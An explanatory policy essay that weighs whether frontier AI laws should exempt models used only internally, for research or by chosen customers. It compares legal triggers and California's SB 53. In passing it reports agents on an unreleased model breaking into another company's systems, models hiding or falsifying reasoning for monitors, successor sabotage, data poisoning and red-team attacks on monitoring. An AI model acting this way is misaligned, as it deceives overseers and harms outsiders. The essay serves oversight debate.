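# Should frontier AI rules exempt systems that never reach the general public?

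## How a powerful AI model can be used without reaching the public

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, such as the models behind the best-known chatbots. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the structure of recent American and European rules for these models to product regulation, in which a company develops a product and then takes on duties when it sells it. Frontier models don't fit this sequence well, because a developer can use a model internally for months before anyone outside the company does, supply it only to a few chosen customers, or keep it in-house permanently. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether a model the public never uses should carry the same duties as one anyone can open in a browser.

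Capability is hard to measure directly, so American laws usually identify a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. California's threshold is 10^26 operations. According to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide to the statute by the law firm Orrick, the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The model must also suit a wide range of tasks, so the law would presumably not cover a weather-forecasting model trained with as much compute.

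### From training to release

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, using text from nearly the whole internet. In post-training, the developer reshapes the model's behaviour, partly by fine-tuning on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Much of what outsiders think of as a model's safety, such as its refusal to help with a weapon, comes from post-training. A developer can therefore have a capable model that hasn't yet learned this behaviour, or a variant that never does. Engineers call the variant a helpful-only model because it complies with any request. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic had helpful-only snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview alongside the standard version during training. At this stage, the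 users are mostly the people building the model.

Testing gives a few more people access to the model. Staff test it for dangerous abilities, and developers often invite outside evaluators to do the same. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. Testers sometimes need the version without safeguards, because refusals hide what a model can do. Anthropic, for example, tested how much a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview helped people with virology protocols, comparing them with people who had an older model or no AI.

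Internal use begins when the developer's staff rely on the model for real work. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for roughly six months before the public launch. Anthropic's staff had an early Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The model also gets broader permissions at this stage. Customers usually reach a model through an interface that meters and logs each request, whereas an internal system, according to Kwon and Casper, may read proprietary code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, and employees may rewrite the standing instructions that govern its behaviour. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) described similar permissions a year earlier in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, but called their account speculative because outsiders had little insight into the companies. More information has come out since, mostly from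 the developers. For instance, Anthropic's chief executive said AI wrote about 90% of the company's code.

Developers largely choose their own safeguards on internal use, such as monitoring outputs, having people review code and limiting which employees have access, and these safeguards vary in strength. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing the test, but outsiders know about these weaknesses only because it did. Outsiders know even less about how companies decide to begin using a model internally, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts with the growing openness about external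 releases.

Under restricted access, a developer provides the model only to outside users it has chosen. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It did not plan to make the model generally available, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. The developer can still vet users and cut off their access, but it no longer directs their work.

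When a developer releases a model to the public, people it has never met can use the model, and safeguards such as refusal training, content filters and terms of service are usually at their most extensive. Users, journalists and independent researchers also start to find faults, which they cannot do with a model they have no access to.

A real model may skip some of these stages or go through them out of order. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, blur the boundaries between development, testing and deployment. Kwon and Casper describe how people can gradually come to rely on an experimental model every day without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. A model may also stop partway through the stages. Mills's report for Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees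 fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), draws on more than two dozen sources. It found that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside them are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

### Internal use, research use and restricted access

Research can overlap with internal use and restricted access because it is defined by what people do with a model, while the other two are defined by who has it. A developer's own scientists may study a model, and so may a university team if the developer gives it access.

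The word "research" also covers two different activities. A team may study the model itself, for example by looking for signs that it deceives its users, or it may use the model to work on another problem, such as an open question in mathematics. The distinction matters most when the other problem is how to build the next AI model. Research and commercial production are then the same activity, and a research exemption, if read broadly, could cover most of a frontier developer's work.

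Writers also disagree about what counts as internal use, or "internal deployment" in more technical terms. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) likewise confines the term to use "within the provider's walls". Charnock and colleagues instead define internally deployed models by their work on "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the developer's core infrastructure, and they include models that are also on sale. Delaney and colleagues also include released models if staff have a version with fewer filters or wider access. They reasonably worry that, if exclusivity is the test, a company could take a model out of the category by selling it to one customer while its own staff kept using it as before. The exclusive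 definition is still more useful for a debate about exemptions, because such an exemption would rest on the absence of outside users.

### Three invented models

Three imaginary cases help show which models a given law covers. Each model took 3×10^26 operations to train, three times California's threshold, so none is too small to be covered.

Model A is a large developer's research model. Its staff use it every day, and the company has never sold it.

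Model B also comes from a large developer, which licenses it to forty vetted companies. No member of the public can sign up for it.

Model C belongs to a company with no products, no revenue and $2 billion a year of development spending.

Model A resembles the unreleased models in Mills's report, and Model B resembles Mythos Preview as used by Anthropic's partners. Model C's developer has finances very similar to those of Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that the company had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion when the chipmaker Nvidia bought a stake in it. The company said the money would let it multiply its computing power tenfold within a year. The similarity may not last, because *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes,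 2026) suggested a month later that a first product could be close.

### Five triggers

A trigger is the event or fact that makes a legal duty apply. Lawmakers have five main options: the model's audience, its entry into a market, its training compute, the size of its developer and the task it performs. The table applies each trigger to the three models. Developer size has two rows because measuring it by revenue and by spending leads to different results for Model C.

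| Trigger | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience: the general public can use the model | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Market entry: the developer supplies it commercially to outsiders | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Training compute above 10^26 operations | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Developer's revenue above $500 million | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Developer's yearly development spending above $1 billion | Caught | Caught | Caught |
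| Task: AI research and development | Caught if staff use it for that | Depends on the forty customers | Caught if staff use it for that |

An audience trigger is the easiest to enforce, since a company cannot launch a product to the public in secret. It suits harms that come from large numbers of anonymous users, but it misses all three models. A market-entry trigger covers Model B, because its forty licences are sales even though the public has no access. It still misses Models A and C, unless the law treats a developer's own use as a kind of supply, as EU law does for some AI systems. Both triggers also need an identifiable event, and a model may come into daily use inside a company gradually, without one.

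Training compute doesn't depend on who uses the model, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is only a proxy for capability, and it is becoming a less reliable one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Models of this type improve when they have more computing power to "think" about a question, which training compute doesn't include. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training.

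Training compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute that generated synthetic training data, and whether work should count twice when a run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point. A developer could also use a model like Model A to discover a more efficient design and then train an equally capable successor below the threshold, and they ask whether that successor should count. They accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set today, which makes this gap less serious for those models. But by then the threshold will also cover many models that are far from the frontier.

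They prefer to regulate the developer. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Frontier companies change more slowly than models do, a high threshold spares start-ups, and the rule can cover risks not tied to a particular model, such as careless handling of an algorithmic secret. The choice of measure matters a good deal, though. California's law uses revenue, and a California Assembly analysis of the bill describes a lighter transparency report for frontier developers that make less than $500 million. The company behind Model C is tiny by revenue but twice the qualifying size by research and development spending.

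A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to look through such arrangements, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms. They acknowledge having a weaker answer to the worry that small developers may one day build dangerous models. California's legislators raised the same concern in the statute's findings, which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). They wrote that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require further legislation.

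A task trigger applies regardless of the size of the model or its maker. It can cover a modest model doing a sensitive job, and it can cover use inside a company if the law names the right job. But legislators have to list the tasks in advance, which is hard when new uses are still appearing, and broad lists include trivial cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a 2025 Texas bill, which covered AI with a material effect on people's access to employment, might have required a small business to write an impact assessment for posting a job advertisement on social media. They add that if a model acquires a tendency to deceive, it will probably do so in training, before it has any task. The privileged tasks that Charnock and colleagues list would make a much narrower trigger aimed at Models A and C, but a regulator would still need some way to learn what the staff were doing with those models.

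Lawmakers can combine triggers, and California does so, with compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to pick out the large ones.

### What an exemption would lift

Rules for frontier models may require developers to publish documents about a model and their safety practices, assess the risks of severe harm, report serious incidents to the authorities, and secure the model against theft and sabotage. An exemption may lift all of these duties or only some, and the case can be much stronger for some than for others. Publication is the most likely candidate, because details of an internal model could give competitors early knowledge of a new training run. Charnock and colleagues accept this point even though they favour more disclosure. The objection doesn't apply to a duty to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because a thief gains the same thing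 whether or not the model was ever on sale. It is also a weak objection to confidential incident reports. California already divides the duties roughly this way. Developers publish a report on a model when they supply it to others, and they give the state confidential summaries covering the risks of internal use.

The question is whether a law that places duties on developers of frontier models should lift some or all of those duties when a model is used only by its developer, serves only research, or goes only to chosen business customers. One position is to exempt such models, so that duties begin when the general public gains access. Another is to cover every frontier model, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. A middle position is a conditional exemption that lasts only while the developer meets stated terms, such as notifying a regulator or staying within a usage limit.

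## The case for exempting systems kept from the public

Hardly anyone campaigns for a law that exempts unreleased models by name. Those who come closest usually oppose a whole bill or want lawmakers to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Their positions imply an exemption for internal, research and restricted models. Much of the argument took place in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a frontier model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California enacted SB 53, its current transparency law, in 2025.

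A coalition led by California's chamber of commerce objected that SB 1047 "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications" (CalChamber, 2024). Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto, saying the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) went further, asking Congress to stop states from regulating the design, development, training or validation of AI models at all, while leaving general laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products in force. The center is a research organisation whose funders include companies on both sides of the question.

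Some legislators have moved partway toward an exemption. According to the California Assembly analysis of SB 53, the bill's sponsors made changes "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed the requirement to publish risk assessments of internal models, leaving a confidential summary for the state's emergency office. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would block state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. But according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would also make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, so that duty would remain, under federal law.

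A full exemption needs a stronger case than any of these people has made alone. Together they supply six arguments for one.

### Exposure grows with the number of users

Suppose that one user in a million will cause serious harm with a frontier model in a given year. A public model with 100 million users would then produce about 100 cases a year, while Model A, used by perhaps 2,000 staff, would produce one every 500 years. The argument's premises are that harm comes from users and that one user is about as likely to cause it as another. If both are true, nearly all the risk comes with public access, and a law meant to prevent harm need not apply before then.

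These numbers are invented, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even after large corrections. Staff face weaker safeguards and have wider permissions than customers, so each could do more damage, but each would have to be 50,000 times as dangerous as a customer to make up the difference.

The premise that harm comes from users is much weaker. A model can act in ways nobody asked for, or a thief can copy it, and neither risk depends much on how many people have accounts. In July 2026, agents running partly on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems during an internal test. Arnold and Llerena (2026) use this incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* to argue for more visibility into such models.

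Defenders of an exemption can reply that the break-in caused little financial loss and no injuries, and that a few models in a few companies are easier to monitor than millions of accounts. A group of business and free-market organisations called the mass-casualty harms behind SB 1047 "theoretical" (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024), and nothing in the July case came near that scale. This is a fair answer about the severity of harm so far, but the number of users still measures only the risk of misuse, which is one risk among several.

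### Dangerous abilities must be tested somewhere

A developer can't find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon without testing it, often with its refusals switched off. Rules on such tests make them slower and more expensive, so developers will run fewer. On this argument, the law should exempt research and testing and regulate the released product.

This argument is strongest against duties that apply very early. Opponents of SB 1047, in a coalition letter published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), objected to making developers "make a positive safety determination before initiating training". At that point there is no model to examine. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry comment on the code that accompanies the EU AI Act, raises the same problem with a later deadline. The draft asked developers for capability forecasts,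 possible systemic risks and mitigation plans four weeks after they first notified the regulator of a model. Training would usually still be under way, and the developer would not have finished the evaluations that would clarify the risks. The comment predicts a "premature, incomplete, and misleading" picture.

Defenders of research freedom also worry about researchers outside the large companies. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications firms, said that SB 1047 would affect independent labs and academics as well as "Big Tech". CalChamber (2024) reported that academic AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford also wrote against the bill. EU lawmakers accepted part of the concern and wrote research exclusions into the AI Act, although *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* finds that these exempt only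 some kinds of internal use.

Universities have less reason to worry about a threshold of 10^26 operations, because they lack the computing power to reach it. The University of California supported SB 53 a year later, though it also stood to host a public computing cluster under the bill. The comparison with medicine somewhat weakens the case for exempting large developers. As Kwon and Casper point out, drug companies must give the American regulator their trial protocols before they test on people, and this requirement hasn't stopped them from running trials.

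A defender of the exemption would answer that drug trials are slow, that AI developers want to avoid such delays, and that frontier companies test constantly. Kwon and Casper accept that an overly narrow research exemption could discourage useful experiments. So there is a good case against making developers ask permission before they train or test. A duty to report test results afterwards is much less likely to stop them from doing so, unless they can escape the duty by not testing.

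Under California's law, large developers send the state confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that never assesses that risk has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies gain by assessing risk badly or not at all when a reporting duty depends on the assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

A reporting duty meant to make internal models safer can lead some companies to stop assessing them. Let *b* be what a company gains from assessing an internal model, *c* the cost of the work, and *r* the added burden of reporting it, which includes lawyers' time, awkward questions from officials and the chance that the file is later used in a lawsuit. Without the duty, the company makes the assessment if *b* > *c*. With the duty, it does so only if *b* > *c* + *r*. Any company whose benefit lies between *c* and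 *c* + *r* therefore stops assessing its model when the duty applies.

An exemption would reduce *r* to zero and restore the old behaviour. But some companies would still assess too little, because *b* includes only what the company gains, such as avoiding damage to its own systems, and not the benefit to strangers.

Arnold and Llerena would instead require a minimum assessment. If skipping it carries an expected penalty *p* (the fine times the chance of getting caught), the company makes the assessment when *b* > *c* + *r* − *p*. Once *p* is as large as *r*, the reporting duty no longer discourages companies from making the assessment. They would also make reporting less burdensome by spacing reports at regular intervals, so that no company has to rush one out before a launch, and by letting companies pool and anonymise their findings.

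California has taken a step towards a minimum standard. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess risks from internal use, so a company that promised assessments and did none would break the law. But the state doesn't prescribe what developers must promise, and a cautious lawyer might advise them to promise very little.

### Staff and business customers can judge the risks

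Regulation often protects people who can't assess a danger or can't refuse it. A developer's staff understand their model better than any official does, and a business customer has lawyers and security experts and can buy from a rival. The argument is that if only these people have access, the law need not protect them because they can protect themselves. American securities law makes a similar exception for investors who can "fend for themselves".

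The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued in its letter against SB 53 that companies using foundation models have "far greater capabilities" than individuals to guard against safety and security risks. The forty companies that license Model B could demand test results, insist on compensation if the model fails, and write limits on its use into the contract.

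All of that protects the forty companies, but not a hospital whose network goes down when an agent built on Model B attacks it. The hospital never signed the contract and had no chance to bargain. The claim about staff also has a problem. When CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet, another trade group, opposed special whistleblower rules in SB 53, they wrote that in research and development "there may be significant disagreement on what actions constitute risk". That is probably true, which is a reason to doubt that staff will settle the question safely among themselves, especially when their employer wants the model finished.

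The best reply is that a customer who might have to compensate the hospital will bargain for better safeguards, which also protect the hospital. This can work only where the hospital could win a lawsuit, so the argument from bargaining depends on the argument from existing law.

### Existing law already applies

Many existing laws apply whether or not the public can use a model. Computer crime statutes forbid breaking into other people's systems. Tort law lets people sue those whose carelessness injured them, contract law enforces what a developer promised its customers, and trade secret law punishes an employee who sells a model's weights. If these laws already cover the harms that an unreleased model might do, special duties add expense without adding protection.

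Fruits and colleagues offer the fullest defence of this view, and point to cases in which old laws applied to new technology. The Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it could do a lawyer's work. iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim that its recruiting software automatically rejected older applicants. Fruits and colleagues also think that safety protocols, disclosures and audits have "little correlation to safety", though they cite no study.

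Supporters of an exemption also argue that regulators should wait until they understand the technology. Rules are hard to undo, so a regulator who acts too early may get stuck with a bad one instead of writing a better one later. Their model is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress stopped the Federal Aviation Administration from setting safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft until 2023, unless a serious accident happened first. Companies had to tell passengers the risks and get their consent, and the industry grew.

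DoNotPay and iTutorGroup, however, dealt with outsiders who could see that something had happened to them. A victim of an internal model may not know which company to sue, and the evidence of carelessness will mostly be in that company's files. Computer crime laws often require intent, which is hard to prove if an agent broke into a system against its developer's instructions. Damages also come too late for the worst cases. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A large enough disaster could cost more than the company responsible is worth.

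There is also some tension in the trade associations' position, since it is hard to rely on liability in place of regulation while asking for less liability. The coalition led by CalChamber opposed SB 1047 partly because it created "significant liability risks to developers" whose models other people misused. Defenders can fairly answer that they accept responsibility for a developer's own carelessness and reject it only for what other people do. On that view, ordinary negligence law should be a decent remedy for accidents with Model A, where the developer is also the user, provided that victims can trace the accidents to the developer.

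The spaceflight example supports an exemption less than Fruits and colleagues suggest. Passengers had agreed to the risk, but people on the ground had not, and the aviation agency kept its power to license launches, investigate accidents and protect the general public. Regulators could also watch every launch, and so gathered the experience that justified waiting. Fruits and colleagues want AI regulators to learn the same way, by observing how developers test systems and what goes wrong, but regulators can't learn this about internal models unless developers tell them. The value of waiting is therefore a good reason to postpone detailed safety rules, and also a reason to require reports in the meantime.

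### Outsiders cannot check compliance

A duty changes behaviour only if somebody can find out who has broken it, and outsiders cannot see how a company uses a model internally. A rule covering internal use would therefore put honest companies at a disadvantage, because they would pay to comply while dishonest ones would not.

Kwon and Casper want more oversight of internal use, but they also provide the best evidence that it would be hard to enforce. Under a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, officials could demand code, training data and model weights from developers, but they would first have to know which developers to ask. A company could run a very capable internal model for years before anyone noticed. Auditors offer limited help at present. The Business Software Alliance says companies have few established ways to choose a competent AI auditor, and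 auditors have no common standards to apply.

Governments check hidden conduct in other industries. Nuclear inspectors work inside American power plants, and whistleblowers report what inspectors miss. New York has begun to identify whom regulators should ask by making large frontier developers register. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used those findings to strengthen their safeguards.

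Those companies volunteered, so we can learn little from their example about how a regulator would fare with an unwilling company. Whistleblowers have to recognise a problem and risk their careers to report it. Penalties may not deter developers either, since California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. The worry about burdening honest companies is therefore legitimate, but it supports better checking at least as much as it supports an exemption. The shortage of auditors is also a poor reason to rule out audits permanently, since the audits that the Business Software Alliance opposed in August 2025 would not have started until January 2030.

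Companies no longer agree on this point. A Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported in 2026 that Anthropic disagreed with other large technology companies over the proposal.

### Reports on internal models are worth stealing

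A useful report on an internal model describes what the model can do and how its developer controls it. Rivals, criminals and foreign governments would want that information, and each office that holds a copy is another place they could steal it from. A reporting duty could therefore create some of the danger it is meant to reduce.

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet warned that, without "ironclad safeguards", SB 53's requirement for confidential summaries "could unintentionally make us less safe". The Business Software Alliance said published safety protocols could be a "roadmap for bad actors". Charnock and colleagues, who favour disclosure, agree that details of safeguards could help an attacker, and add that a misaligned model might use those details to avoid its monitors.

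They propose giving the public a general summary, perhaps after a delay, while regulators or trusted outside experts see sensitive material through secure channels. California's emergency office, for example, must limit access to its summaries to staff who need to know, and need not release them under the state's public records law. The model itself, the most valuable thing to steal, stays with the developer whether or not anyone writes a report. Kwon and Casper think competition gives developers an incentive to spend too little on protecting it.

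A defender of the exemption can still argue that a summary safe enough to send to a state office may be too vague to be useful. Kwon and Casper complain that officials have no independent way to verify these summaries, and Arnold and Llerena think that reports lose much of their value if they stay inside one state agency. Yet sharing them more widely, or adding detail, would increase the risk of theft. This seems a strong argument for limiting reports to a few recipients with good security, possibly a single federal office, and for keeping technical details out of routine reports, but it doesn't affect the duty to protect the weights.

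### What the exemption depends on

The arguments about testing, checking and secrecy mostly concern how to write a duty. Even if they are all correct, the result could be fewer reports, later deadlines and better-protected files rather than a full exemption. Defenders of a full exemption have to assume that harm rises mainly with public access, so that Models A, B and C are much safer than a comparable public model simply because few people can use them. They also have to assume that other laws cover the remaining harm, including harm to people who never dealt with the developer.

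Both assumptions can be tested against evidence. The first is harder to defend if unreleased models harm outsiders after being stolen or by acting unexpectedly, even when few people have access to them. The second holds only if victims can find out which model harmed them, prove fault and collect damages from a developer able to pay. If either assumption fails, defenders of the exemption would need another reason to oppose all duties on unreleased models, though they could still argue for light ones.

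## The case for covering frontier systems whoever uses them

Supporters of wider coverage believe that a frontier model can do serious harm before it has any customers, so they want a developer's duties to begin when it first uses the model itself. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) compares frontier developers to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which are regulated even if they sell nothing.

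Supporters have different reasons for this view. Stix and colleagues, mostly researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, worry about losing control of internal models and about the power such models could give to whoever runs them. They address their recommendations to companies rather than legislators, so their work supports legal duties only indirectly. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, also stress national security and want the American government to evaluate more unreleased models. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules that place duties on the company that develops the models, so who uses a particular model would matter much less.

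### The strongest models may have the fewest restraints

A developer's most capable model is often one that outsiders can't use yet. GPT-4 is one example, and Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* lists it among a few big cases that outsiders would have liked to know about sooner. But the post treats early knowledge of capabilities as secondary, and notes that some company researchers say inside information hasn't much changed their view of the risks.

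Stix and colleagues give two reasons to expect weaker restraints on internal models than on public ones, which would make the internal models' greater capability more worrying. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so staff who want results have a reason to remove them. A developer also has less commercial reason to restrain a model that only its employees see, because the developer's reputation depends mostly on its products.

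Delaney and colleagues think harm requires means, motive and opportunity. Internal models provide more of the means than public ones because they are more capable, and more of the opportunity because they can often reach training systems and security controls. The motive could come from a malicious employee, or from the model itself if training has given it goals its developer didn't intend. If the model acts on its own, the number of staff who use Model A matters less than how many copies are running and what each copy can change.

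Employees who spoke to Mills for Axios in November 2026 said recent advances had made unreleased models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write misleading versions of it for human monitors. The employees are anonymous and their claims are hard to check, but they are familiar with the companies' internal debates and have little commercial reason to call their employer's best models unsafe.

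### Models that build their successors

If a model writes training code, generates data or grades other models, its faults can pass into the next model and eventually into a public release. Kwon and Casper therefore describe internal use as "upstream" of public use. Acharya and Delaney call it "successor sabotage" when a model corrupts the development of later models. This could take little data. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 study in which as few as 100 poisoned training examples were enough to manipulate a model's output.

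Anthropic has published several measures of how much of this work its models do. The best known, the share of its code that Claude writes, is a poor measure of research because much code is routine. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, from June 2026, also describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

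By August, Anthropic believed that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Charnock and colleagues cite a company figure of an average fourfold gain in productivity among staff using Mythos Preview. Both figures could be right, since a researcher who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run for Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

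Stix and colleagues calculate the effect of a larger acceleration. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a developer needs only a third of the computing power to reach the same performance a year later. They suppose that an internal model raises the yearly gain to ninefold. Efficiency would then triple every six months instead of every year, because two triplings make a ninefold gain. That is twice the normal speed, roughly the level Anthropic said it had not reached in August.

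Runaway progress would require each new model to speed up work on its successor by more than the last one did. That might not happen, because good ideas may become harder to find and testing them may take more computing power, and the calculation accounts for neither. But even if the speed doubled only once, there would be half as much time to check each model before it starts helping to build the next. Anthropic itself has warned, in a paper that The Decoder describes, that rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood". If a law applied only when a model was released, regulators would get their first look after several models had already helped to build their successors.

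### Stolen weights and stolen ideas

A thief who copies a model's weights can train away its refusals and run it without the developer's monitoring. AI Frontiers argues that a rival government has a particular reason to want unreleased models. In 2025 a frontier training run cost close to $1 billion and needed chips that American export controls restrict, so theft could be cheaper than training. A government would have to steal a model before its release to catch up with the leading developers rather than stay some months behind.

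Delaney and colleagues caution that an internal model would probably be no easier for outsiders to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. The risk of theft is therefore a reason to protect both equally, rather than to impose heavier duties on internal models.

Developers have good reasons to protect their models, but these are probably not enough, according to AI Frontiers. The research organisation RAND has proposed five levels of security for frontier AI, the highest of which should withstand the world's most capable attackers. Reaching the top level would be prohibitively expensive for a single company and could slow its research. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as meeting the second level. Some security work, such as fixing widely used open-source software, helps a company's competitors as much as the company that pays for it.

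Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that, without stealing a model, a foreign adversary could steal an important algorithmic secret and use it to train powerful models of its own. A law that covered only models would miss this risk, even if it included unreleased ones. Testing models separately can also miss risks that arise when a developer uses them together. For example, a highly autonomous model may lack the knowledge to make biological weapons, while a weaker model has that knowledge but can't act on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan are unsure how, if at all, the law should regulate a developer's secrets and internal governance, but they don't want the law's basic structure to rule out such regulation.

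### Power that outsiders cannot see

Stix and colleagues also fear that a company, or a few people inside it, could gain great power before anyone else knew. Outsiders can follow AI progress by trying new products and watching companies build data centres, but they might miss it if an internal model speeds up research mainly through better software. The company could then have the equivalent of an enormous skilled workforce while its public products looked much the same.

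Ball and Ramakrishnan give the fairly ordinary example of a developer using a powerful model to make money on financial markets. Stix and colleagues imagine a far more extreme case, a coup in which a few people use AI for hacking, persuasion and planning that would once have required many conspirators. This scenario is speculative, and people planning a coup would probably be willing to file false reports. But regular reports could still reveal earlier changes, such as a growing gap between internal and public models, or a very capable model that only senior executives can use.

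Public use sometimes exposes this kind of influence. In early 2025, it emerged that xAI's Grok 3 chatbot had at one point been instructed to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Outsiders had a chance to notice because Grok was a public product. If somebody gave Model A a similar instruction, only the developer's staff could find it.

### What a release trigger rewards

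Suppose a large developer finds that its new model is dangerous. The table, based mainly on Kwon and Casper's comparison, shows the developer's main duties if it releases the model and if it uses it only internally.

| Rule | If it releases the model | If it keeps and uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| A pure audience trigger | All duties | None |
| California's SB 53 | A public report on the model, as well as the duties for internal use | A published safety framework, confidential quarterly summaries and incident reports |
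| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | A detailed report to the regulator, as well as a safety framework and incident reports | Mainly a general safety framework and incident reports |
| Proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Evaluation by the government, with a ban on release if the developer does not comply | A duty to hand over material on request, which the release ban cannot enforce |

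These differences can affect whether a developer releases a model. Let *S* be the profit from selling access to the model, *L* the loss from giving competitors a tool that speeds up their own research, and *D* the cost of duties that apply only on release. The developer gets the benefit of internal use either way, so it releases the model if *S* > *L* + *D*. If the duties also applied to internal use, it would pay *D* in both cases and release the model if *S* > *L*. A release trigger therefore gives the developer a reason to withhold any model for which *S* lies between *L* and *L* + *D*. Suppose selling access to Model A would bring in $500 million in profit, cost its developer $450 million in lost advantage and add $100 million in compliance costs. The developer would keep it in-house under a release trigger, but would sell access if the duties applied to internal use too.

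If the model is dangerous, this may be better for the public. But the developer can also avoid duties that have little to do with customers, such as protecting the weights or checking what the model does on its own. The effect also depends on the size of *D*. A public report costs little compared with a large developer's revenue, so current laws probably keep few models off the market. Mandatory audits or strict liability could have a much larger effect.

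Competition may give companies a stronger reason than the law does to withhold their models. Stix and colleagues expect that income from selling access could become small compared with the gains from automating a company's own research. If the first company to build a far more capable system could take most of the market, it would have a strong reason to deny its rivals the tools to catch up. Companies still release new models frequently. If they stop releasing their most capable ones, a law triggered by release would not cover those models, even if complying with it cost nothing.

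Safety concerns could also lead companies to reserve future frontier models for internal use, as some people in Mills's report want. Outsiders might then get access only through products for fields such as business, science and mathematics. Others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more time for security work.

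If the companies do keep such models in-house, a law that covers only systems available to the public would exempt the models their own employees consider too dangerous to release. Anthropic's statement is also hard to reconcile with a full exemption, though accepting responsibility isn't the same as asking for regulation. In remarks on the Institute for Law & AI's website, the institute's Mackenzie Arnold says he thinks voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and wants mandatory incident reporting.

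### Industries with rules that apply before sale

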